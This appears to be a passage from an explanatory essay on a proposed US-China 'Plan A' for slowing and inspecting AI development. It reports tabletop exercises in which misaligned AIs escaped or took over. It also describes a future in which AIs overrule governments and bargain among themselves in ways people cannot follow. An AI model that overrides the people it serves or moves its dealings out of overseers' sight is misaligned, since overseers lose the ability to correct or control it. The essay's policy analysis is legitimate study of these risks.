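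He would also either enforce the American export controls on chips or repeal them, because smuggling might leave China unable to say where its own chips were, and so unable to prove its honesty even if it wanted a deal. For the negotiations, he points to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly while their governments spied on each other. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in daily contact, rather than a single signing ceremony that settles everything.

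His team has run about 100 tabletop exercises. The United States and China agreed to shut AI down fairly often, though not in most games, and usually after an AI had escaped and it was too late. Three or four games ended with an international slowdown, a secret government project and a rogue AI at large at the same time.

About ten other games began with both governments already interested in something like Plan A. These went much better on average, though in roughly two of them the players limited compute without finding out what companies used it for. In those games, alignment research made little progress, a new American administration removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Since the players started out wanting a deal, these games don't show how often real leaders would want one.

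After the Hugging Face break-in, Kokotajlo raised his estimate that policymakers will choose Plan A from 15% to 18%, as Lawfare reported, and lowered his estimate for the default of racing ahead from 30% to 20%. Friedman gives the individual authors' published range as 3–15%. If Kokotajlo's 18% is right and the deal then has a 52% chance of lasting ten years in good condition, the chance that policymakers choose it and it lasts that long in good condition is about 9%.

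### Which weaknesses remain

The most important fix is the date. In 2029, nobody in Plan A has built a superintelligence, so the two governments don't have to rely on one to negotiate for them, and people have a better chance of understanding what they are inspecting. A hidden cluster of chips is also less dangerous when the best AI can't yet run AI research alone. Plan A replaces OpenBrain's five-month path from a misaligned model to an aligned superintelligence with a decade of work and an open-ended pause.

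The recommended deal also removes the deception. China's leaders would know the terms and could keep their government, so their consent would be meaningful. Other countries, which have about a fifth of the world's compute and no part in the July 2028 treaty, would join it within a year or two.

Plan A still relies on trust, however. It turns out well only if regulators can recognize a dangerous model, just as the slowdown ending turns out well only if Safer-4 is aligned. Kokotajlo says the regulators' most likely mistake is to approve a dangerous model, and that this is also the most likely way for the plan to fail. He expects the risk to be greatest in the first years, before regulators have learned much.

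The 2026 deal also has to address shifts in power that Consensus-1 was supposed to make harmless. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start, because (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3. The two countries therefore have to limit economic growth as well as AI, although few governments have ever agreed to restrain their own growth to reassure a rival. The deal sets up monitored zones for the new industries and caps growth at one doubling a year.

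Plan A still includes AIs that can overrule a government. Around 2040, once countries are sure that the AIs are aligned, they let them control the most dangerous decisions. An AI could then refuse a leader's order to launch nuclear weapons. Different countries' AIs would settle remaining conflicts through what Alexander calls "incomprehensible economic bargaining among themselves." The July 2028 treaty reaches a similar point after three months with one aligned superintelligence, while Plan A allows eleven years and lets the public watch most of the research.
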